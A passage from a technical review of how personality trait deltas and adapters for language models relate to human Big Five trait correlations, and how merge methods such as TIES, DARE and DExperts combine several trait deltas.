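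A third possibility, which matters more for deltas, is that two traits correlate because they share a facet, even if nothing else connects them. Enthusiasm, for example, fits both extraversion and agreeableness. Baines and colleagues wrote their constitutions facet by facet, so a shared facet could put similar material into two deltas.

### Why the deltas may not match people

The correlation between two lists of scores is the cosine between them after subtracting each list's average. But in a human study each list has one entry per person, while a delta has one entry per weight. For example, conscientious people may also be calm because both traits come from a settled upbringing. Training a model on orderly replies doesn't give it that upbringing, so its replies won't necessarily become calmer.

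In the 134-adapter project, an adapter trained for low extraversion on Qwen3.5-4B raised emotional stability by 27% of the available room and lowered extraversion by only 21%, according to the persona-curvature wiki. This is apparently because quiet replies read as calm. Among people, however, introverts are slightly less emotionally stable on average.

Human trait correlations are also symmetric, but the side effects of adapters are not. An openness adapter can lower conscientiousness while a conscientiousness adapter raises openness, so no single correlation describes both effects.

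### A fair test

A fair comparison would use deltas trained from the same random initialization and subtract each trait's low-pole delta from its high-pole delta to remove what the two share. One could then correlate the ten pairwise cosines between the five resulting directions with the ten human trait correlations.

Correlating the two tables is a better measure than counting matching signs because adding a constant to every cosine doesn't change the correlation. If the shared part remained, all ten cosines would be positive. Six of the ten human correlations are positive when the table uses neuroticism, so six signs would match even if the deltas contained nothing about personality.

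The test also needs a baseline made by shuffling the trait names rather than the pairs, because pairs that share a trait aren't independent. *Mostly Reading* does this for its document adapters, because its 11,175 pairs come from only 150 adapters. The overlap between adapters had a correlation of 0.122 with the similarity of their documents. This was 4.4 standard deviations above the shuffled results but explained only 1.5% of the variation, so a relationship can be real and still be too weak to be useful for prediction.

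Five traits can be matched to their names in 120 ways, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/120, or 0.8%, even if the match is perfect. Five traits also give only ten pairs, so the estimated correlation is very rough. If the pairs were independent, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. The thirty facets of the Big Five would give 435 pairs, and Goldberg's 100 adjectives would give 4,950.

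*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) compares the trait correlations of models and humans for six traits. To measure how well people match other people, it repeatedly splits a sample of 200 people into two groups of 100 and compares the groups' correlations. A model can't be expected to match people more closely than the two groups match each other.

No published work seems to have compared the similarities between five weight deltas with human trait correlations. Baines and colleagues published the cosines between their ten adapters but didn't compare them with human data. They listed correlations between the traits, in people and in text, among the possible reasons for their adapters' side effects.

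### Side effects of ten adapters compared with people

The closest evidence comes from the ten adapters that the 134-adapter project trained from Baines and colleagues' constitutions. The persona-curvature wiki reports their side effects but no signed cosines between them. For each trait, the table below shows half the difference between the effects of the high-pole and low-pole adapters, in points on the judge's 1-to-7 scale. Taking the difference removes any shift that both adapters cause. If the side effects followed the human pattern, all twenty would be positive.

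| Pair of traits | Shared human factor | Effect of the first trait on the second | Effect of the second trait on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, agreeableness | none | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| Extraversion, conscientiousness | none | −0.60 | +0.25 |
| Extraversion, emotional stability | none | −0.54 | +0.08 |
| Extraversion, openness | Plasticity | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | Stability | −0.37 | +0.04 |
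| Agreeableness, emotional stability | Stability | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| Agreeableness, openness | none | −0.39 | +0.18 |
| Conscientiousness, emotional stability | Stability | +0.69 | +0.37 |
| Conscientiousness, openness | none | +0.43 | −0.50 |
| Emotional stability, openness | none | +0.02 | −0.14 |

Eleven of the twenty effects are positive, about as many as expected by chance. Conscientiousness and emotional stability go together, as they do in people, but extraversion and openness, the two traits in Plasticity, if anything lower each other. The smaller entries may well be noise, and side effects on behaviour aren't cosines, so this doesn't replace the fair test. Still, predicting these side effects from the human table would have worked no better than guessing.

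### Five factors from 134 adapters

In the larger set, after preference training, adapters for adjectives at the same pole of a Big Five trait had similar weights, but adapters for opposite poles did not. With the sign of every low-pole adapter reversed, the average cosine is 0.16 between adapters for the same trait and −0.01 between adapters for different traits.

The average of −0.01 is evidence against a human-like general factor. If the five traits rose together in the weights as they do in people, adjectives from different traits would have a positive average similarity after this reversal. Individual pairs of traits could still be related, with positive and negative relations cancelling out in the average.

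The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden dimensions that could explain why some adapters resemble each other. Their draft post, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, names the five factors they found Warmth, Competence, Fearful withdrawal, Arousal and Imagination. To compare these with the Big Five, they used Tucker's congruence coefficient. It is the cosine between a factor's loadings, which show how strongly each adjective goes with the factor, and a target list. The target for extraversion has 1 for each high-extraversion adjective, −1 for each low-extraversion one and 0 for the rest. These are the results on the companion site, *Personality in weight space*:

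| Recovered factor | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness | Good vs. bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | −0.05 | 0.66 | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Competence | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Fearful withdrawal | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Arousal | 0.54 | 0.08 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Imagination | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.09 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

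The best matches run from 0.41 to 0.68, while psychologists usually want at least 0.85 to call two factors fairly similar. The target lists probably make 0.85 harder to reach, because they treat every marker of a trait as equally strong, while real adjectives vary in strength. Three factors each match one trait much better than the others. The other two, Fearful withdrawal and Arousal, mix extraversion with emotional stability. Despite its name, Fearful withdrawal has courageous and assertive words at its positive end, so extraversion and stability go together there, as they do in people. In Arousal they go in opposite directions.

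The last column compares each factor with a target that separates good traits from bad ones, much as the human general factor does. A factor that matched one Big Five trait perfectly would score 0.447 against this target. All five factors score lower, so none of them mainly separates good traits from bad ones.

According to the companion site, the researchers chose five factors so that they could compare the result with the Big Five. The number was not a finding of the analysis. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than random data would produce, kept nine at one assumed sample size and five at a more cautious one. The sample size had to be assumed because the data are 134 weight changes, not answers from people, and have no true sample size.

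Two control sets of 100 adapters each show where the structure comes from. In the set trained with half of the answer pairs swapped, the factor analysis found no factors. For the other set, the researchers left each trait's training data intact but labeled it with the name of another trait. This produced eight strong factors that matched the Big Five labels no better than chance. When the researchers matched each adapter to the data it was trained on, they recovered the original factors with a congruence of 0.98 or more. The factors therefore depend on the content of the answers, and they can resemble human trait structure only as closely as the teacher's text does.

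Nine of the ten adapters for whole traits were closest to the recovered factor that matches their trait. The high-neuroticism adapter was slightly closer to low extraversion than to low emotional stability on the project's Big Five axes, which fits the tendency of neurotic people to be less outgoing. But the ten adapters had the same teacher as the 134 and almost the same training prompts, so some agreement was to be expected.

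### Warmth and competence in a model's activations

The strongest match with human trait correlations comes from activations. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) uses 77 million ratings that volunteers had given to fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two scales are close in the human data if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

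Geng and colleagues built the model's table by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct act out both ends of each scale in everyday scenarios. They averaged the activations at one layer for each end and took the difference. This gave 385 directions, and they compared the similarity of each pair with its value in the human table. The two tables correlated at 0.765 over 73,920 pairs, while shuffling the trait names gave correlations around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037. Part of the match could come from synonyms, since any model that knows English will put "kind" near "nice". When they removed pairs from clusters of near-synonyms, the correlation was still 0.708.

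Two dimensions account for 59% of the variation among the directions. The larger one (37%) is about competence and separates knowledgeable, diligent and precise from ignorant, lazy and vague. The other (22%) is about warmth and separates friendly, cheerful and forgiving from cold, gloomy and vengeful. Psychologists found nearly the same two dimensions in 1968, when they asked people which trait words go together.

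Warmth and competence group traits differently from Stability and Plasticity. Agreeableness and conscientiousness both belong to Stability in the questionnaire studies, but kindness belongs to warmth and diligence to competence. The difference may arise because the questionnaire studies mostly record how people describe themselves, while the volunteers recorded their impressions of characters. A language model learns from text in which people describe one another, so it is not surprising that its activations match impressions. This doesn't mean that they match how traits combine in real people.

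The researchers tested only one model and didn't check whether it uses these directions when it writes. Other models do show signs of a common pattern. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) computed Big Five directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. In both, neuroticism pointed away from the other four traits, most of all from conscientiousness and extraversion, which matches the sign of its correlations in the human data. The two models' cosine tables correlated at 0.900.

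The similarity between two trait directions depends on the method used to extract them. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions as 406 fictional characters with known Big Five scores. When they used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted each trait, the five directions were nearly orthogonal. When they instead took the direction of greatest variation for each trait, with the same model and characters, the directions tended to align. Similarities that resemble human trait correlations under one method are therefore weak evidence about what another method would give, let alone a set of weight deltas.

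### Factors that don't start from human traits

All the studies above begin with words for human personality, which makes them more likely to find a human arrangement of traits. *Persona Cartography* also describes a search that doesn't begin with the Big Five. Baines and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns, in which a simulated user played one of 25 types of person in one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-choice questions. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for questions whose answers varied together.

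The analysis found four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism (how much the model lectures) and epistemic caution (how carefully it treats uncertain claims). They describe how an assistant differs from one conversation to another, and none of them is a Big Five trait. The factors partly replicated on other models, but they depend on the 72 questions, because the analysis can't find a dimension that no question covers.

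The researchers then trained adapters for initiative, the factor that explained the most variation. The amplifier raised initiative, while the suppressor was weaker and less specific. Both lowered epistemic caution. So even adapters for an axis derived from the model's own behaviour had side effects, which suggests that human trait categories aren't the only cause of them.

The 134-adapter project also looked for a non-human trait by finding the widest gap between its adapters. The researchers first thought the gap might be a disposition that English has no word for. They trained adapters for three words that seemed to fit it ("cavalier", "blasé" and "insouciant"), but these ended up farther from the gap than some existing adapters. Steering the model toward the gap also predicted the judge's scores no better than steering in a random direction. The gap exists geometrically, but there is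 no good evidence that it corresponds to a trait.

### Where a human-like pattern would come from

If a fair test did find that similarities between deltas match human trait correlations, there would be at least three possible explanations, each with different consequences for adding deltas.

The first explanation is that the model learned from its training text which traits go together. Fine-tuning on one trait would then also strengthen the traits associated with it, including unintended ones. The results of Geng and colleagues support this, as does a comparison in the 134-adapter project. The researchers prompted unmodified Qwen with each character description and measured the change in its activations. The cosines between these changes correlated at 0.70 with the cosines between the adapters. Qwen wrote the answers in this comparison, so the teacher's answers can't be the only source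 of the pattern. But the descriptions were the same in both cases, so their wording could be a cause.

A second explanation is that the deltas may be similar because the trait descriptions use similar language, whatever the model believes about people. Wording may not be enough to explain the similarities, though. *semanticfa* (2026) compared 50 Big Five questionnaire statements using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Every pair had a positive cosine, from 0.394 to 0.938. Two extraversion statements with opposite meanings had a cosine of 0.63, and only some of the neuroticism statements formed a clear group. An arrangement based only on this kind of similarity would be much less orderly than the adapters' arrangement. The teacher for the 134 adapters also wasn't allowed to write the trait adjective in its answers, so the adapters couldn't just learn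 that word.

The third explanation is that the similarities come from the teacher's stereotypes. In the 134-adapter project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the character descriptions and GLM-4.5-Air wrote the answers. If GLM-4.5-Air tends to make agreeable characters calm as well, the agreeableness adapter learns both traits. The control with changed trait names fits this explanation, since the adapters matched the answers rather than the names. Baines and colleagues found that a different teacher gave adapters with essentially the same behaviour, which makes a quirk of one teacher less likely but doesn't rule out a stereotype that many language models share.

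The stereotype explanation is the easiest to check, because a judge could score the teacher's answers on all five traits before any training. If the agreeable answers also scored high on emotional stability, a developer could rewrite or filter them, which should shrink the side effect. If the answers differed only in agreeableness and the trained model still became calmer, the cause would have to be in the model itself, and better training pairs wouldn't remove it.

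The deltas of Sun and colleagues would add a useful comparison because they could reflect human trait correlations through the Facebook users whose writing is behind BIG5-CHAT. Testing both kinds of delta on the same Llama model could show whether those derived from real people match the human correlations more closely than those derived from a teacher model's portrayal of a trait.

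## What TIES and DARE do to summed trait deltas

Human trait correlations help little in predicting which deltas will disturb one another. A merge method that resolves conflicts would make such predictions unnecessary, and researchers have tried two on personality deltas, TIES and DARE. Both edit individual entries of the deltas before combining them. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, DARE slightly improved control over the five traits on both Llama and Qwen, while TIES made no difference on Llama and did a lot of damage on Qwen. DARE's gain is probably real, but it probably doesn't come from reduced interference, because DARE leaves the expected interaction between two deltas unchanged.

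### How TIES works

Prateek Yadav and co-authors proposed TIES in 2023 to stop deltas from cancelling out where they push the same weight in opposite directions. It has three steps:

1. Trim: in each delta, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect signs: for each weight, add up what is left in all the deltas. The sign of the total becomes the sign for that weight.
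3. Average: for each weight, average the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros and entries with the opposite sign.

The method then multiplies the result by a scale and adds it to the starting weights. Here are the steps for an extraversion delta and an agreeableness delta with four weights each, keeping half the entries:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
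| Extraversion delta | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Agreeableness delta | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Extraversion, trimmed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeableness, trimmed | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total after trimming | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TIES result | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both deltas raise weight 1 by 0.5. TIES applies that change once, while the plain sum applies it twice. This is attractive for trait deltas because a plain sum of five counts their shared component five times. On weight 2 the deltas have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel in the plain sum, while TIES keeps the extraversion change and drops the agreeableness change.

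TIES also has a drawback in this example, because its result is exactly the trimmed extraversion delta and the agreeableness delta contributes nothing. The result has a cosine of 0.33 with the original agreeableness delta, compared with 0.78 for the plain sum.

In a real model, each trait's delta determines some of the disputed weights, but both traits are still weakened. For two unrelated deltas of equal length with normally distributed entries, the plain sum contains each delta at full strength. The TIES result without trimming contains each at about 66%, and about 29% of its squared length points along neither delta, so the merge includes some changes that neither training run made.

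Under the same bell-curve assumption, even two similar deltas, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, have opposite signs on about 39% of the weights.

### How DARE works

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE sets each entry of a delta to zero with probability p, the drop rate, and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. At a drop rate of 0.5, about half the entries become zero and the rest double.

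Suppose that the random draw for the extraversion delta above drops weights 2 and 3, and the one for agreeableness drops weights 1 and 4. The deltas become (1.0, 0, 0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6, 0.4, 0), and their sum is (1.0, −0.6, 0.4, 0.6). The plain sum was (1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). Any single draw can miss by a lot on a single weight, but the average over all draws is correct. For an entry d,

average = p × 0 + (1 − p) × d/(1 − p) = d

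DARE preserves the expected value of every entry of every delta, so the expected DARE sum is the plain sum. A layer multiplies its inputs by thousands of weights and adds up the products, so the errors DARE introduces in separate weights mostly cancel, and the layer's output stays close to what it would be without DARE.

Yu and colleagues checked this on WizardMath-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. After DARE removed 90% of the delta's entries, the activations in each layer still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original ones. Without the rescaling, it fell to about 0.68. With 99% of the entries removed, the 70-billion-weight version still performed well, while the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions failed.

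DARE works only when the deltas are small. In the models that Yu and colleagues studied, fine-tuning usually changed a weight by less than 0.002. When they computed a coding model's delta against the wrong starting model, many entries exceeded 0.01, and dropping 10% of the delta's entries cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.41 to 0. Trait deltas from ordinary fine-tuning should be small enough. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained Llama for about 470 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.000005. With the usual optimisers, which move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, few weights could have changed by more than about 0.001.

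Zeroing random entries of an adapter's product BA destroys its low rank, so a developer has to store the result as full matrices.

### Why DARE halves the cosine but not the interaction

Dropping changes a delta's length. The average square of an entry after DARE is

(1 − p) × d²/(1 − p)² = d²/(1 − p)

so at a drop rate of 0.5 the squared length doubles. If each delta has its own random draw, the expected inner product of two deltas stays the same, because the draws are independent and each entry keeps its average. The cosine divides the inner product by the two lengths, so it shrinks by a factor of 1 − p. A cosine of 0.35 becomes 0.175, and with billions of entries a single draw comes very close to this value.

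Counting weights leads to the same conclusion. With two deltas and a drop rate of 0.5, only about a quarter of the weights still receive a change from both. Each change on those weights is twice as large, so their product is four times as large, and the sum of the products over all weights stays the same on average.

DARE also preserves the average of the cross term s₁s₂D₁ᵀHD₂, which gives the interaction between two deltas, because each part of the term multiplies one entry of D₁ by one entry of D₂, and DARE drops those entries independently. DARE does change the averages of D₁ᵀHD₁ and D₂ᵀHD₂, but each of these involves only one delta.

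DARE also leaves the shared component as strong as before. It lowers the cosine between deltas by adding random changes to each one, and these make the merged change longer. The sum of five deltas of length 1 with pairwise cosines of 0.35 has a squared length of 12, which rises to 17 after DARE with a drop rate of 0.5.

### Results for five traits

Sun and colleagues applied TIES, DARE and the two combined to the same 32 profiles, at the same scales of 0.1 to 0.4, that they had used for the plain sum. The table gives the average correlation between a trait's scale and its score, in the interview and in the word counts. The prompt row is for the adjective prompts.

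| Method | Llama, interview | Qwen, interview | Llama, word counts | Qwen, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.575 | 0.548 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 | 0.209 | 0.103 |
| Plain sum with DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.304 | 0.242 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 | 0.282 | 0.248 |
| Prompt | 0.834 | 0.883 | 0.289 | 0.364 |

In the interview, DARE closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the plain sum and the prompt on Llama, and about a fifth on Qwen. On the word-count score, the plain sum with DARE slightly beat the prompt on Llama, the only case in these averages where added deltas did so. That score is unreliable, though, so this is weak evidence that added deltas can beat the prompt.

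Agreeableness and neuroticism gained most from DARE on both models. On Llama, neuroticism rose from 0.420 to 0.560 and agreeableness from 0.525 to 0.641, while openness stayed at about 0.55. On Qwen, agreeableness rose from 0.406 to 0.519 and neuroticism from 0.626 to 0.715.

On Llama, TIES alone stayed within 0.033 of the plain sum on every trait. On Qwen, it made all five traits worse. Extraversion fell from 0.668 to 0.356 and neuroticism from 0.626 to 0.199. Adding DARE to TIES brought Qwen back to about the level of the plain sum with DARE.

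### How much the tuning matters

Sun and colleagues chose a trim rate of 0.7 for TIES and a drop rate of 0.5 for DARE. They tried 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each, merging five deltas at a scale of 0.4 and comparing the correlations with the trait scores. The plain sum has no such setting to tune. Picking the best of five noisy results makes a method look better than it is, by a little over one standard error if the five are equally good. They don't describe a separate search for Qwen. If they reused the Llama settings there, DARE's gain on Qwen doesn't have this bias, and TIES may have had a poor setting.

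The meaning of the trim rate is also unclear. The main text calls 0.7 the trimming rate, which sounds like the share of entries removed, but the appendix describes it as the share kept. The appendix is more specific, so 0.7 is probably the share kept. If the entries follow a bell curve, removing the smallest 30% reduces a delta's squared length by only about 1.5%, while removing the smallest 70% reduces it by about 22%. If 70% of the entries were kept, then, trimming barely changed the deltas, and whatever hurt Qwen came from the election, the averaging or the scales.

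The same confusion doesn't affect DARE, because at 0.5 the share dropped equals the share kept.

### Is the gain from DARE real?

DARE's gains of 0.071 on Llama and 0.065 on Qwen are each a little under two standard errors, by a rough calculation. A correlation of about 0.6 computed from 128 models has a standard error of roughly 0.06. If the errors for the five traits are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.026, and the difference between two methods has one of about 0.04. The true standard error of the difference is probably smaller, because both methods used the same deltas and profiles.

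The consistency of DARE's improvement is more convincing than its size. DARE beat the plain sum on nine of the ten combinations of trait and model and trailed by 0.001 on the tenth. If DARE had no effect, so many wins would be unlikely.

Sun and colleagues repeated every experiment five times but report no spread between the repeats. They also don't say whether each repeat used a new random draw for DARE or only new text samples from the same merged model. Repeats that only resample text can't show how much the result depends on DARE's random draw.

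### What could explain the gain

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced interference, because random dropping leaves less overlap between the ten deltas. Dropping does reduce the number of weights that more than one delta changes, but it doesn't change the expected interaction between the deltas or the strength of their shared component.

The results for TIES don't support their explanation either. TIES is designed to resolve conflicts between deltas, and it also counts the shared component only once. If overlap were the main problem, TIES should have helped, but it left the interview scores unchanged on Llama and lowered them on Qwen.

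A control could test this explanation by using the same random draw for all five deltas, so that every weight keeps either all five changes or none. The inner product and the squared lengths then both double, and the cosine stays the same. If the gain survives, the lower cosine didn't cause it. An even simpler test would be to apply DARE to single deltas at scales between 0.1 and 0.4. A single delta has no others to interfere with, so an improvement would mean that DARE does something useful other than separating traits.

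A somewhat stronger response to each delta would be enough to explain the higher correlations. If scores rise in a straight line with the scales, raising the correlation from 0.575 to 0.646 requires a slope about 20% steeper with the same scatter. For Qwen the figure is 18%. Raising every scale by a fifth in the plain sum might therefore produce much the same gain, if the extra scatter from the other four deltas didn't grow too. It is unclear why DARE would make the response stronger, since a random change of the same length as the delta should mostly cancel out. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, a random direction hardly interacted with a code delta.

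Rounding is a more speculative explanation, but it is easy to check. Sun and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. Fine-tuning changes are not much larger than this. In one of the coding models studied by Yu and colleagues, most weights had changed by less than 0.0002, about three steps. Suppose a trait delta changes a weight by one step and no other delta changes it. At a scale of 0.4, the change is 0.4 of a step, which is lost when the merged weight is rounded back to 16 bits. DARE doubles the entries it keeps, so the change becomes 0.8 of a step and rounds to a full step. It keeps half the entries, so the average change is half a step, close to the intended 0.4.

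Rounding would also distort the plain sum by preserving shared changes while erasing many trait-specific ones. At a scale of 0.4, five deltas that each raise a weight by one step add up to two steps, but a one-step change in only one delta shrinks to 0.4 of a step and rounds to zero. All of this depends on the number format of the saved merged models, which the paper doesn't give. Adding the deltas in 32-bit numbers and running the model in that format would show whether rounding matters. If it does, the plain sum would improve and DARE would lose its advantage.

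### Why DARE may rescue TIES

DARE preserves the expected sum of the deltas, but not generally the expected result of TIES, because TIES averages only the entries that are left. Suppose five deltas each raise a weight by 0.1. TIES alone changes the weight by 0.1. With DARE at a drop rate of 0.5, each surviving entry becomes 0.2, so their average is also 0.2, however many survive. DARE drops all five entries in only one of 32 draws on average, so the expected change is about 0.19. DARE therefore nearly doubles the strength of a TIES merge on weights where all the deltas agree. The increase is smaller where they disagree, and on average there is no increase where only one delta changes the weight.

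This might be why Qwen recovered from 0.313 to 0.608 when DARE was added to TIES. If TIES alone made the merged change too weak, doubling it would help without separating the traits any further. Raising the overall scale of TIES without DARE would test this.

Yu and colleagues offer another explanation for why DARE helps TIES more than it helps the plain sum. Trimming removes small entries that still matter, but after DARE many entries are already zero, so trimming removes those instead. This explanation doesn't fit the Qwen deltas well, whether 0.7 was the share of entries kept or the share removed. If 70% were kept, trimming after DARE with a drop rate of 0.5 would remove only zeros, but it would have removed very little even without DARE. If 70% were removed, trimming would still have cut about 40% of the entries that survived DARE.

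TIES without DARE has also failed on ordinary skills. Yu and colleagues merged 13-billion-weight Llama 2 models that other groups had fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics and coding. For each merge, they chose a scale of 0.5 or 1.0. For TIES, they also chose whether to keep 50%, 70% or 90% of the entries.

| Merge | Test | Plain sum | Plain sum with DARE | TIES | TIES with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
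| Instructions + maths | Maths word problems | 66.34 | 66.26 | 15.77 | 36.16 |
| Instructions + code | Programming (HumanEval) | 31.70 | 35.98 | 0.0 | 18.29 |
| All three | Instruction-following | 69.03 | 69.28 | 65.91 | 72.50 |
| All three | Maths word problems | 58.45 | 56.48 | 62.55 | 58.00 |
| All three | Programming (HumanEval) | 18.29 | 23.17 | 21.95 | 29.27 |

The maths model alone solved 64.22% of the word problems, so merging it with the instruction model by TIES destroyed most of its ability, while the plain sum preserved it. DARE raised the plain sum's score in 11 of the paper's 17 comparisons and the TIES score in 14. It seems to help a plain sum modestly and unreliably, and to partly repair the damage from TIES. The personality deltas on Qwen showed roughly the same pattern.

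DARE's benefit nearly disappears on older and smaller models. For BERT and RoBERTa, which classify text rather than generate it, Yu and colleagues report that DARE improves the plain sum by an average of 0.36% and TIES by 0.84%.

### How the scales enter a TIES merge

In a plain sum, a scale of 0.4 means multiplying the delta by 0.4 and adding it, but in a TIES merge it can mean several things because the method ends with an average. Sun and colleagues give the scales for their TIES merges but not the formula that applies them.

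If the code multiplies each delta by 0.4 and then averages, the change to a weight where all five deltas agree is only a fifth of the plain sum's. The total scale of 2.0 that limits the plain sum would then matter little for TIES, which could probably use much larger scales before the model stopped following instructions. Comparing the two methods at the same nominal scale would be biased against TIES.

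Some merging software instead takes a weighted average, dividing by the sum of the scales, so equal scales cancel out and raising all five together has no effect. A profile at a scale of 0.1 would be the same model as the profile at 0.4, and only 32 of the 128 merged models would be distinct.

The published correlations would not reveal such a fault. Suppose a trait's score depends only on the pole, with every high-pole model scoring 4 and every low-pole model scoring 2. The correlation between score and scale would still be 0.91, because the high-pole scales are all positive and the low-pole scales all negative. The correlation therefore mostly measures whether the two poles differ, and only weakly whether the strength of a trait can be adjusted. This is also true for the plain sum and DARE. It would be better to compute the correlation separately for the high-pole and low-pole models, over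 the four scales from 0.1 to 0.4. A method that ignored the scale would then get a correlation near zero.

The correlation can't show whether DARE reduced cross-trait effects, either. Smaller cross-trait effects would raise the correlations, but so would a stronger response or less random variation between answers.

It is also unclear how much the methods reduce general ability, because Sun and colleagues don't give separate instruction-following scores for TIES and DARE merges. DARE makes the merged delta longer, so the safe total scale might be below 2.0 with it. Sun and colleagues also used TIES to add a personality delta to a version of Llama that reads images. The altered models' reactions to photographs tended to match the trait, but they tried no other merge method there, so the experiment provides little evidence about TIES itself.

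### Newer merge methods

Later methods mostly try to be more selective about which part of each delta to keep. *Parameter Competition Balancing for Model Merging* (2024) sorts merge methods by whether they handle competition between weights within a delta and competition between deltas. TIES selects entries by size and DARE selects them at random, and neither gives the surviving entries of a delta different scales. The paper's own method adjusts a coefficient for each weight. For personality, this could preserve a small but important change that TIES would trim, but a method that estimates importance from the values in the deltas still has no information about which changes carry a trait.

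*Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) adjusts a delta by whole layers, weakening it where it resembles general instruction-following and strengthening it in layers that seem specific to the task. In merges on Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, raising the scale from 0.5 to 1.0 hurt performance noticeably less with this method than with the others. The paper also combines the method with TIES, with DARE and with both.

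This may suit trait deltas better than TIES does, because their shared component is also a general manner of answering. It would help only if that manner and the traits sit in different layers, and the evidence on this is thin. Sun and colleagues compared the activations of their single-trait models with those of unmodified Llama on the personality questions. They found that the activations become less similar with depth, with larger drops in similarity after about layer 16. But differences in activations accumulate from layer to layer, so this doesn't show that the later layers' weights hold the trait.

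Another option is to search for better scales. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) uses TIES, DARE and other methods to merge models that screen text for unsafe content. It chooses each model's weight by Thompson sampling, which tries a setting more often the more likely it seems to be the best. Its version of TIES takes a weighted average, so a model with a larger weight counts for more on the entries where several models agree.

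A search like this would suit the personality case well, because Sun and colleagues used one scale for all five traits even though the deltas differ widely in strength. For a personality profile, the obvious target to minimise is the distance between the five measured trait scores and the five intended ones. Unlike the correlation, this target would penalise a delta for moving the wrong trait. The search would have to score many merged models with a judge, which takes more compute than adding deltas but still requires no training.

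No published work seems to have tested these newer methods on personality deltas. For now, the evidence favours a plain sum with DARE over TIES for combining traits, though slightly larger scales or more precise arithmetic may give the same gain.

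## Combining trait adapters and experts without one fixed sum

TIES and DARE edit the deltas, but the result is still one fixed set of merged weights. Other methods keep the trait models or adapters separate and combine their outputs, or adjust how much each adapter contributes. Combining outputs removes the interaction between deltas inside the network, but traits that favor different words still conflict when the model picks the next word. Some of these methods come from work on toxicity, film reviews or programming, and there is little evidence about how well any of them combines several personality traits.

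### Adding next-word scores

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, leave the original model unchanged and fine-tune two more. One, the expert, learns from text with the wanted attribute, and the other, the anti-expert, learns from text with the unwanted one. For each next word, all three models compute their logits, and the method combines them:

combined logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the original model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. The formula multiplies each word's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At α = 2, a word that is twice as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert has its probability multiplied by four before rescaling.

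Liu and colleagues first discard unlikely words, keeping only the original model's top choices that together make up 90% of the probability. The experts can then reorder the remaining words but can't bring back a discarded one. This protects fluency, but it may weaken a trait that depends on unusual words, such as the insults of a very disagreeable character.

DExperts reduces toxicity by steering GPT-2 Large with an expert trained on about 1.4 million harmless internet comments and an anti-expert trained on 160,000 toxic ones. Across 10,000 harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 13%. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a larger model, rose from 25 to 32, but human raters found the steered text as fluent as GPT-2's. When trained on only about 650 toxic comments, the method still did about as well as the strongest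 earlier one.

In a separate experiment on sentiment, each expert learned from fewer than 5,000 film reviews. The share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94% on neutral prompts and reached 36% on prompts that had led only to negative text.

Without the other two models, the positive expert produced 80% positive text on neutral prompts, with a perplexity of 64, compared with 46 for the combination. It also tended to write about films whatever the prompt was. The anti-expert had learned the same tendency from negative reviews, so subtracting its logits removed much of it. For the same reason, subtracting the delta for one pole of a trait from the delta for the opposite pole removes the component they share.

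### Several experts at once

The formula extends to any number of attributes by adding a pair of models for each:

combined logits = z + α₁(z₁⁺ − z₁⁻) + α₂(z₂⁺ − z₂⁻) + …

Liu and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote but did not explore it.

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are the logits of an extraverted and a careless model, and z those of the original model. If the original model serves as both anti-experts and both strengths are 1, the extended formula gives z₁ + z₂ − z. This is the prediction that *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* compares with the output of merged models. Combining outputs therefore gives exactly the additive result that a weight merge only approximates, with no cross term between the deltas, however large they are.

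The guarantee covers the scores for the next word after a given text. It doesn't cover the trait scores of whole replies, because each chosen word changes the text that all the models continue.

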